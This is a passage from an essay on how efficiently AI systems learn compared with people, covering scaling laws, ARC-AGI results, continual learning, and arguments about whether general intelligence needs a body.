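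The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome can still hold compact rules for wiring a brain, and he thinks those rules give animals many abilities at birth and let them learn others very fast. Patel similarly suggests that evolution found good settings for learning, while the learning itself takes place during a person's life. Evolution might have supplied the drive to explore or a readiness to see the world as made up of objects, but it could not have supplied vocabulary or the rules of the road.

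A stronger reply is that by their first driving lesson, a teenager has spent 16 years learning how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what road signs mean. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters in a simple platform game. Volunteers normally finished it in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the ladders, enemies and other objects so that players could not recognise them, they took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. The disguises made little difference to a learning program, which had no prior knowledge of the objects.

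Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster at that game. The true factor is probably larger, because players of the disguised version still knew that objects persist and that pressing a key moves something on the screen.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data. In a reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he proposed a fairer comparison, in which a general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get 30 hours of practice in a real car. He argued that no existing program could learn to drive this way, because companies would otherwise have used it instead of their far more laborious methods.

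The essay's author thinks hardware explains part of this. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for a network with about 32 billion weights, while the brain has over 100 trillion synapses. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is still hundreds of times more driving than a teenager's lessons, and nobody has tested the idea.

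Patel's other reply to the argument from evolution is about skills that a model learns after pretraining. Someone who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write sample answers and scoring rules. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice.

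### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models learn more from the same text, so a model as large as the brain might need no more data than a person does. Patel tested this idea with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to the results of several hundred training runs in 2022:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

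Developers who want the lowest error for a given amount of compute have to balance model size, N, against the amount of data, D. At the best balance, the size term, A ÷ N^α, is about 0.82 (β ÷ α) times the data term, B ÷ D^β. If the model became infinitely large, the size term would fall to zero, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total error. The model would then need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28)), which Patel rounds to ten. Even an infinitely large model would therefore close little of a 100,000-fold gap.

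The calculation shows that size alone is not enough with the training methods behind the formula, but it does not show where people would fall on the same curve. As a reader of Patel's essay objected, people are worse than language models at predicting the next token, so they would never reach the error that the calculation holds fixed. Another pointed out that a small drop in prediction error could bring a large gain in some other ability, such as learning from a few examples.

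Developers have also had little reason to use text sparingly, because the internet supplied so much. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using four times as much fresh text. In 2025 Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training set. Adding these documents to the training data achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have brought. Both methods use more compute to get more out of the same data.

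### Training on small amounts of data

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest researchers have run since 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from as much language as a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has encountered, or on at most 10 million in a stricter version. The organisers then test each model's grammar, its understanding of sentences and how well it generalises.

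The best entries in the first contest scored higher on these tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Their designers had improved the network's layout and training method. Many other entrants tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple text and moving to harder text, but this rarely helped much. In the 2024 contest, entries that used more compute generally did better, even though all had the same number of words to learn from.

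BabyLM shows that a model can learn much of English grammar without trillions of words, but not that the amount of text a child encounters would be enough to learn the law, medicine and programming that people expect a chatbot to know. No person knows all of that, so part of the gap in word counts between people and models reflects how much more the models learn.

Game-playing programs have made clearer progress. The Atari 100K test gives a program 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, to learn each of 26 old video games. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) estimated that the amount of play needed to reach a given score on Atari games had been halving every 10 to 18 months. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that passed the human level on the 100K test, partly because it used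 larger networks.

EfficientZero V2 followed in 2024. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, its mean score across the 26 games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human score on 15 games, mostly fast ones that reward the player often, but did very poorly on some others. In Private Eye, a detective game that requires long exploration for rare rewards, it scored about 100 points to the human's 70,000.

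EfficientZero V2 learns a model of how the game responds to its actions and uses it to try out moves without playing them. It also reassesses old games as it improves. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program, learned to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft entirely from recordings, by practising inside its own simulation of the game. It used a hundredth of the data that earlier programs had needed.

A comment on the LessWrong essay objects that simulated games still count as experience. If AlphaZero had played only 100 real games of chess and another 40 million in its own simulation, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. This is a fair point about whether machines learn as people do, but it matters less for whether they can surpass people, because real experience is often scarcer than computer time. Tirelessness does help with learning here, since a program can practise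 all night in simulation on what it experienced during the day. The simulation has to be accurate, though, and a hospital is much harder to model than Minecraft.

### The ARC-AGI tests

**In-context learning** is when a model with fixed weights picks up a new task from material in its context window, such as the manual for new software. Measuring the training method's efficiency means counting all the trillions of tokens used in training. But to judge whether a finished model can pick up a new task as fast as a person, we should count only the experience each gets with that task, just as we don't count a teenager's childhood as part of their driving lessons.

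The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, measure the second of these. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses more complex rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 24% in the 2025 contest, although ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, had kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

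ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions they take, so wasteful trial and error lowers the score. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that those two models were still below 1% in May.

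Scores then rose very quickly:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – | 62.7% for $26,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | – | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | – | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | – | 81.2% | – |

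The July scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Small systems also improved. In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

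In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The second set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories to fit the context window. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used the second set-up to solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard one. Much of the apparent inability to learn was therefore due to limited memory.

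Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score depended on software that rival developers cannot use. Chollet had already accepted settings of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general-purpose settings fair if all of a company's customers can use them and the company did not develop them for the test. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what the system can do, though the standard score is better for comparing companies.

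To compare learning speeds, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the developer's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had originally compared systems with the second-best person on each level, but it dropped that standard because, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, a single lucky early choice could decide the score. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-6 Astra learned faster than a typical successful player, but not that it learned faster than the best players.

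GPT-6 Astra was also expensive, at $19,000 for the whole set of games. ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The model's cost per game would match the $13 only if the set contained nearly 1,500 games, and it has far fewer.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that current AI cannot learn new things from a small amount of experience. But they cover a narrow kind of learning, because the games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and respond immediately. ARC Prize itself says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world. Although the test games are hidden, developers may also have trained their models on similar games after seeing the public examples.

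### Why models don't keep what they learn

**Continual learning** means making lasting improvements from experience while in use, without losing earlier skills. People do this all the time, but a language model with fixed weights can't.

Developers keep the weights fixed partly because of a problem called **catastrophic forgetting**. A network uses the same weights for many skills, so training it on a new skill can ruin one it already has. This can happen even in a network with only two weights, a and b, that receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs a × x + b × y.

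1. At first both weights are 1. The network has learned to answer 2 when x and y are both 1.
2. Its developers now want it to answer 3 when x is 1 and y is 0. It currently answers 1.
3. Because y is 0 in the new example, b has no effect on the answer. Training changes only a, which rises to 3.
4. The new answer is right, but when x and y are both 1, the network now answers 4 instead of 2.

Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers. Training on a mixture of the old and new examples finds these weights, but training on the new example alone does not, because nothing in it depends on the old one. Developers who update a large model likewise mix old material in with the new, which works but makes each update slower and more expensive.

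Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, gives another reason to keep a model's weights fixed. If a model changed with every conversation, malicious users could teach it to behave badly. The computer scientist Yejin Choi added that safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that had changed since testing.

AI companies use several substitutes. A model can search a database of notes from earlier conversations or work with a very long context window. Developers can also add a small set of new weights on top of the fixed ones, which suits modest adjustments better than new skills. The largest context windows hold about 2 million tokens, or some 25 novels. An agent that worked nonstop and wrote 40 tokens a second, the average in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, would fill one in 14 hours, not counting anything it read. It would then have to condense its history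 or drop part of it.

Notes work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of when a paragraph is too long. A model that starts each task by reading a manual gets the facts, but not the judgment that an employee also develops over a year in the job.

Some researchers are trying to change the weights themselves. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Another Google method, Nested Learning, changes some weights quickly and others slowly, so that new information does not immediately overwrite old skills. A test model built this way forgot less than standard models, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and its tests did not cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual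 learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

The more striking results of 2026, including the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, have come from giving models better memory while leaving their weights fixed. Faisal reports that in the winning paper of that year's ARC contest, the model had a record of everything it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects this approach to be enough, because he thinks that as systems grow, their behaviour will become indistinguishable from human continual learning. That is plausible for work in which a written record captures what matters, but games with fixed rules are the easiest example of such work.

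### How serious the gap is

Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Sutskever agreed on Patel's podcast later that year. Patel's main evidence is that, in his view, models have improved mostly because of more and better data, not because they learn more from each example. He notes that openly released models trail the best private ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't easily copy secret training methods, so he infers that data must matter more. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since rivals could also be discovering similar methods themselves.

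Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it satisfactorily in 2026.

Byrnes argues that imitation, the basis of pretraining, cannot produce a continual learner. Suppose one program learns by changing its own weights, and developers train a second network, with fixed weights, to predict what the first will do. The second network might succeed for the first few minutes. But to predict the first program's behaviour after a million updates, it would have to compute the combined effect of all those updates inside its context window. The only practical way to get that result is to run the first program and let it learn, which is no longer imitation.

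This is a good argument against expecting continual learning to emerge from more pretraining alone. It does not rule out adding a separate method for updating the weights, and Byrnes thinks there is a much better learning method that nobody has found yet. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI. Another writer, Yarrow Bouchard, takes the same gap as evidence that AGI is far off, since nobody knows how to close it. We can't tell from the size of the gap which of them is right, because it doesn't indicate how hard the missing idea is to find.

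A different objection is that many skills have no data to learn from, so even a model that learned a thousand times more from each example would learn nothing. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that the internet is full of computer code but contains only descriptions of most other work. A model can read any number of articles about negotiating with an armed group without seeing a record of what the negotiators did at each step.

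Reed does not think AI companies can simulate the missing practice. He argues that an AI system inside a data centre could not reliably check whether it was improving at a job it had never done. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that one benchmark's automatic graders accept. He also argues that some information does not exist until people act, so no simulation can reveal what customers will pay for a new product if they don't yet know themselves.

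Reed's argument is more about where machines must learn than whether they can. People also lack these records and learn to negotiate by negotiating, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person could do the same once someone gave it the work. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible, but expects it to come through long and expensive use across the economy rather than suddenly inside a laboratory. He published his essay in May 2026, when the best models still failed at almost every ARC-AGI-3 game. Their success since then shows that they can learn some unfamiliar tasks by trying them, without records to study. We don't yet know whether they can learn tasks with slow and unclear results, such as running a company, in the same way.

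Scott Alexander answers those who think AI needs a fundamentally new idea in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026. He estimates the waiting time with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting at least s more years is:

t ÷ (t + s)

Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, nine years before he wrote. The chance of waiting at least three more years for an equally important idea is therefore 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, and the chance that one arrives sooner is 25%. The same calculation gives a 25% chance that an idea as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, arrives within about five years.

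This is enough to show that AI may not be far away even if it needs a new idea. The percentages deserve little confidence, because they rest on one rule of thumb and on Alexander's choice of which past discoveries count. They also give the chance of any major idea, including one that has nothing to do with learning efficiently. But far more people work on AI now than in 2017, so the wait could be shorter than the rule suggests.

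### What slow learning costs per copy

Machines may not need to learn efficiently to outperform people in practice, because one training run serves every copy. The cost of each instance is:

T ÷ n + r

T is the one-time cost of training, n is the number of instances that use the result, and r is the cost of running one instance. For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose it costs $10 billion to train a model and $200,000 to train a human specialist:

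| Instances | Training cost per instance |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion |
| 50,000 | $200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The model costs 50,000 times as much to train as the specialist, so with 50,000 instances running, the training cost per instance equals the cost of training one specialist. With a million instances, it falls to a twentieth of that. As Patel points out, companies can spread the cost over billions of sessions, so even extremely inefficient training can pay off. A person who had to read all the world's public code to become a competent programmer would not finish before retirement age.

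Spreading the cost of training across instances saves money only for skills that many instances need. Suppose that teaching a model one company's unusual order process costs $1 million in data and training, while a new employee learns it in two weeks on $4,000 of pay. Training the model would be cheaper per worker only if more than 250 instances did that job, and the company may need just five. If the process changes every year, the company has to pay for training again each time. In-context learning can greatly lower this cost when a written explanation is enough to teach the job.

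People therefore keep their advantage longest in work that is rare, changes quickly or depends on experience that nobody has written down. Patel thinks many office jobs involve more of this work than they seem to, including programming, which many people expect AI to take over first. In his June 2026 essay, he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than when he wrote it.

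## Testing whether general intelligence needs a body

A language model learns mostly from text and has no limbs. Many critics think that such a system can never match human intelligence, because people learn and think with their bodies. Their objection combines three claims that need different evidence:

- **Understanding.** A system without a body cannot understand anything, because nothing connects its words to the world. It would count against this claim if such systems could reason correctly about things they have never sensed.
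- **Learning.** Some skills come only from acting in the world. Testing this means comparing what systems learn from text, video or simulation with what they learn from physical practice.
- **Scope.** To surpass humans across the board, a machine must also surpass them at physical tasks. This follows from the everyday meaning of "everything", so what matters is how well machines do those tasks now.

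A machine might explain perfectly how to make an omelette but fail to make one because it drops the eggs. That would count against the claim about understanding, but the machine would not yet have surpassed people at cooking.

### The classic arguments

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case that general intelligence needs a body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to symbols, and Dreyfus argued that human skill does not work this way. A learner driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road. Rules also need further rules about when they apply, and those need others in turn. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs, which make some features of a situation stand out as relevant.

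Part of this criticism doesn't apply to neural networks, because they learn from examples rather than written rules. Dreyfus acknowledged this in the 1992 edition of his book, but replied that any set of examples fits many possible generalisations, and that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, emotions and kind of body. Language models are strong evidence against this for verbal tasks. They usually generalise in ways that people find sensible, probably because human writing is full of clues about what people consider relevant. His argument holds up better for skills that leave few traces in writing, such as carrying a full tray through a crowd.

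The sociologist Harry Collins argued against Dreyfus by citing the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, but she spoke with great intelligence about what she had learned from books others read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body with feelings, an inside and an outside. Her case shows that a person can understand a great deal without sight or skilled hands, but it can't show that a mind needs no body, because every human has had one.

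The psychologist Stevan Harnad stated the problem about words more exactly in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters. A person who already speaks another language might decipher them, but someone with no first language would never learn what they mean. Harnad's solution was **grounding**, a connection between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

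Harnad's later work suggests that this takes less contact with the world than it might seem. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues traced which words dictionaries use to define others, and found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the rest. If a system could learn that 1% from cameras and microphones, it could in principle learn the rest from text. Many AI models already train on images and sound as well as text.

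Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further than Harnad by questioning whether intelligence needs internal symbols at all. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes robots he built in layers. The lowest layer kept a robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places it could see. Each layer linked sensors to motors without a central map, because the robot could look at the world again whenever it needed information. One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, went round the offices collecting empty drink cans.

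Brooks supported this approach with the history of evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but humans have existed for only a few million years and writing for about 5,000. He inferred that moving and perceiving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning and language would be fairly simple once a machine could move and perceive. Language models have since reached a high level of reasoning without first learning to move, so bodily skill is not a necessary first step. But Brooks was right that movement would be hard.

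Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had noticed the same pattern, now called **Moravec's paradox**, in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but he found it difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that evolution had refined the brain's sensory and motor systems over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and people are not yet very good at it. A task that feels effortless to people can therefore still require a huge amount of computation.

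A second explanation is that AI has far less data to learn from on physical skills. The internet holds trillions of words but hardly any records of the forces a hand applies when it ties a shoelace. Both explanations might be true, and both imply that physical skills will be slow to automate, but not impossible. Moravec expected robots to match people within decades.

### What text can teach about colour and space

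Colour is a good test of the claim about understanding, because a model trained only on text has never seen any. Such a model represents each word as a list of numbers, so researchers can calculate how far apart it places any two colour words. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compared these distances with those in a standard colour space, where distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two sets of distances matched significantly, though better for warm colours than for cool ones.

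A match of this kind might be useless to the model. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could apply its knowledge. They gave GPT-3, which had trained only on text, some examples of colour names paired with the numerical codes that screens use. The largest version could then name colours from parts of the colour space that the examples did not cover. It did something similar with "left" and "right" in small grids of numbers.

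To check whether GPT-3 was just recalling codes from its training text, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, so that every name had a new code but kept the same neighbours. GPT-3 still did fairly well, but it did badly when they shuffled the codes at random, which destroyed the relations between colours. The model had apparently learned from text how colours relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to connect that structure to something outside language. Harnad's second-language learner does something similar when cracking a code.

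Language models also represent geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed place names to Meta's Llama 2 and recorded the activity of its units. They looked for one weighted sum of those activities that would predict each place's latitude and another that would predict its longitude. The sums gave good estimates for places they had left out when finding the weights. The method worked much better for cities around the world than for locations within New York City. Nobody had given the model a map, so it must have learned the layout from the way people write about places.

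Text leaves larger gaps where knowledge depends on movement. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from language models. The models' ratings matched people's closely on qualities such as how pleasant a word is, less closely on sensory qualities, and least on actions, such as how much something involves the hands or feet. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on visual qualities. This suggests that lacking a sense leaves a specific gap in knowledge, which data from that sense can partly fill.

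Studies of people who have been blind from birth show a similar pattern. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The two groups agreed fairly well on size and shape and least on colour, even though colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. Blind participants seemed to reason from the kind of animal more than they relied on memorised facts.

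Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) then asked blind and sighted people why things have the colours they do, in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Participants judged, for example, whether two objects of the same kind would probably have the same colour. The two groups gave very similar answers, even for invented objects on an imaginary island. Both expected natural things of one kind to match in colour and most manufactured things to vary, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had therefore learned how colour works without ever seeing it, although they were less sure of the colours of particular things.

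These people had other senses and had handled objects all their lives, so their knowledge does not prove that text alone is enough. But together with the experiments on models, it makes the strong claim about understanding hard to defend, at least if understanding means being able to draw correct conclusions. Even if a model does not know what red *looks like*, neither does a person blind from birth, and nobody would say that such a person understands nothing.

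### World models, video and simulation

Yann LeCun, who argues that even human intelligence is not general, makes a modern version of the claim about learning. He thinks language models lack an adequate **world model**, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. A child who pushes a cup towards the edge of a table can foresee that it will fall without putting this into words. LeCun argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that machines should acquire this ability mainly by watching the world.

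Predicting every detail of a video would waste most of the effort. In a film of a windy street, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and it rarely matters. LeCun's design works on summaries instead:

1. One network turns the part of the video seen so far into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. Another network turns a missing or later part into a summary of its own.
3. A predictor tries to get from the first summary to the second.
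4. Training rewards accurate predictions, while a safeguard stops the networks from cheating by giving every scene the same summary.

The summaries tend to omit unpredictable details. A robot can use the predictor to predict the results of many possible sequences of movements. It then carries out the first step of the sequence whose predicted result is closest to its goal, and plans again.

LeCun's team at Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. The model trained first on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It then controlled arms in two laboratories that were new to it, and picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. The model did most of its learning about objects without acting. But it still needed some recordings of actions to learn the effects of its own movements, which fits a weak version of the claim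 about learning.

Simulation can replace even more of the physical practice. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network to turn a Rubik's Cube with a robotic hand, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. An ordinary program worked out which turns to make, so the network only had to learn the finger movements. No simulation of a hand is exact, so the researchers kept varying the friction, the size of the cube and other conditions until the network worked under almost any combination, including the real one. The real hand completed 60% of the solutions that took 15 turns, but only 20% of the hardest ones, which took 26. The network trained only in simulation, so a network can learn at least some fine motor skills without physical practice, although this one was far from reliable.

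### The abstraction barrier

A more recent objection is that current models might be unable to form basic new concepts from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues call this the **abstraction barrier** and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, cause and gene. The models can combine these concepts very well, but if the hypothesis is right, they would surpass people only through speed and memory.

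Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, without calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. That seems right, but nobody alive before Newton could have done it either. The theory took many people more than two centuries of experiments and mathematics. A fair comparison would give the machine the same time, instruments and colleagues.

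Lerchner's published argument, in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), is about whether computers can be conscious, not whether general intelligence needs a body. He argues that physical processes are continuous, and that they count as computing with symbols only because some experiencing being has sorted them into a limited set of meaningful states. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on how AI might produce novelty, applies this argument to concepts and argues that computers may depend on already having the abstractions people expect them to generate.

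Even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, it does not follow that machines' abilities are limited. He accepts that a computer could simulate the behaviour of a conscious being. If it could simulate a physicist well enough, it would write down the same new theory, and the theory would be just as useful to everyone else. An argument for a limit therefore has to rest on what machines can do in practice, where the evidence is mixed.

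AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, is a limited counterexample. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Lisa Schut and colleagues found chess concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people, then taught them to grandmasters. AlphaZero had therefore formed useful concepts that it could not have copied from people. But chess already comes divided into pieces, squares and legal moves, so AlphaZero did not have to find the basic units itself.

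An experiment on planetary orbits tested that harder step. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. They wanted to see whether it would find the single law of gravity behind them. The model learned some regularities, but it produced a different law for each solar system, and all of them were wrong.

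The result probably reflects the model's training as much as it reflects machines in general. Training that rewards accurate predictions doesn't push a network toward one simple law if a collection of rough rules predicts well enough. Other programs search for short equations directly. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, note that such programs have recovered from data many of the equations in a famous set of physics lectures. These programs were limited in a different way, because people had already chosen which quantities to measure.

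Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or field theory. They list AI examples for the first two groups but put only a question mark for frameworks. They also think the field is moving away from finding new frameworks, because its most visible successes, such as protein folding and weather forecasting, come from networks that predict accurately without giving an explanation. They attribute this trend to researchers' choices about what to build, so the trend isn't evidence of a fixed limit.

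AI has gone further in mathematics, which needs no sensory data. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan saw a real conceptual advance in the disproof because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. The AI also drew heavily on ideas from existing papers, as most mathematicians do. If there is a barrier, it doesn't block all new concepts, and nobody has shown where it lies.

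Genewein and colleagues suggest that machines might get past it by learning from raw sensor data and interacting with the world. They add that new concepts about nature would still need testing at the pace of physical experiments. A machine doesn't need a humanlike body for this. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an experiment at Yale University in which Anthropic's Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collects the results. Claude can do a week's worth of human work in one night. The laser and detectors let it act on the world and observe what happens where human hands and eyes could not.

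### The 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test of whether AI can make great conceptual leaps. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, developers would train a system on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him as saying that a system that could do this would be AGI.

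Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* sets out his reasons, which start from a division of reasoning into three types:

- **Deduction** draws out what follows from given rules.
- **Induction** finds patterns in data.
- **Abduction** proposes a cause that would explain something surprising.

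Zahavy accepts that language models can deduce, find patterns and do ordinary abduction, as when a doctor chooses the illness that best explains a patient's symptoms. But he thinks they cannot invent a kind of cause that nobody has yet described. AI models learn by reducing their errors, and before 1915 there was almost no error to reduce, because Newton's theory fitted nearly every observation. The main exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by proposing an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. An AI trained to fit the data would probably have added a planet too.

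Zahavy thinks Einstein made progress by imagining bodily experiences. Einstein realised that someone in free fall would not feel their own weight, and that a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through space could not tell the acceleration from gravity. This would support the claim about learning if imagining such things required a body. But Einstein had never been in an accelerating lift in space. He worked out what would happen there, and a program with a good physics simulation might do the same.

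Einstein also had a reason to doubt Newton's theory that didn't depend on new data. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, but Einstein's 1905 theory allows nothing to travel faster than light. Such a contradiction is a kind of error, and developers could train a system to look for these even when every measurement fits.

A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it looks. Einstein proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he used this to predict that the Sun bends starlight. At least the earlier paper would be in the training data. According to The Decoder, Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if it started from Einstein's assumptions. A system that passed with a 1911 cutoff would have shown great mathematical skill, but it might not have made the leap that Zahavy considers impossible, so a 1906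 cutoff would be a better test.

Developers can't run the test by telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. They have to train a new model on old text, and several teams have done this:

| Model | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|
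| Machina Mirabilis | Before 1900 | Gave a few suggestive answers about modern physics but mostly failed |
| TypewriterLM | Up to 1913 | Mostly kept to its cutoff in a test of historical knowledge |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | Wrote very simple programs in a modern programming language |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built Machina Mirabilis to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. According to 张, he described observations to it that physicists of the time could have made, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. When he asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light consists of particles. But the model didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics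 texts.

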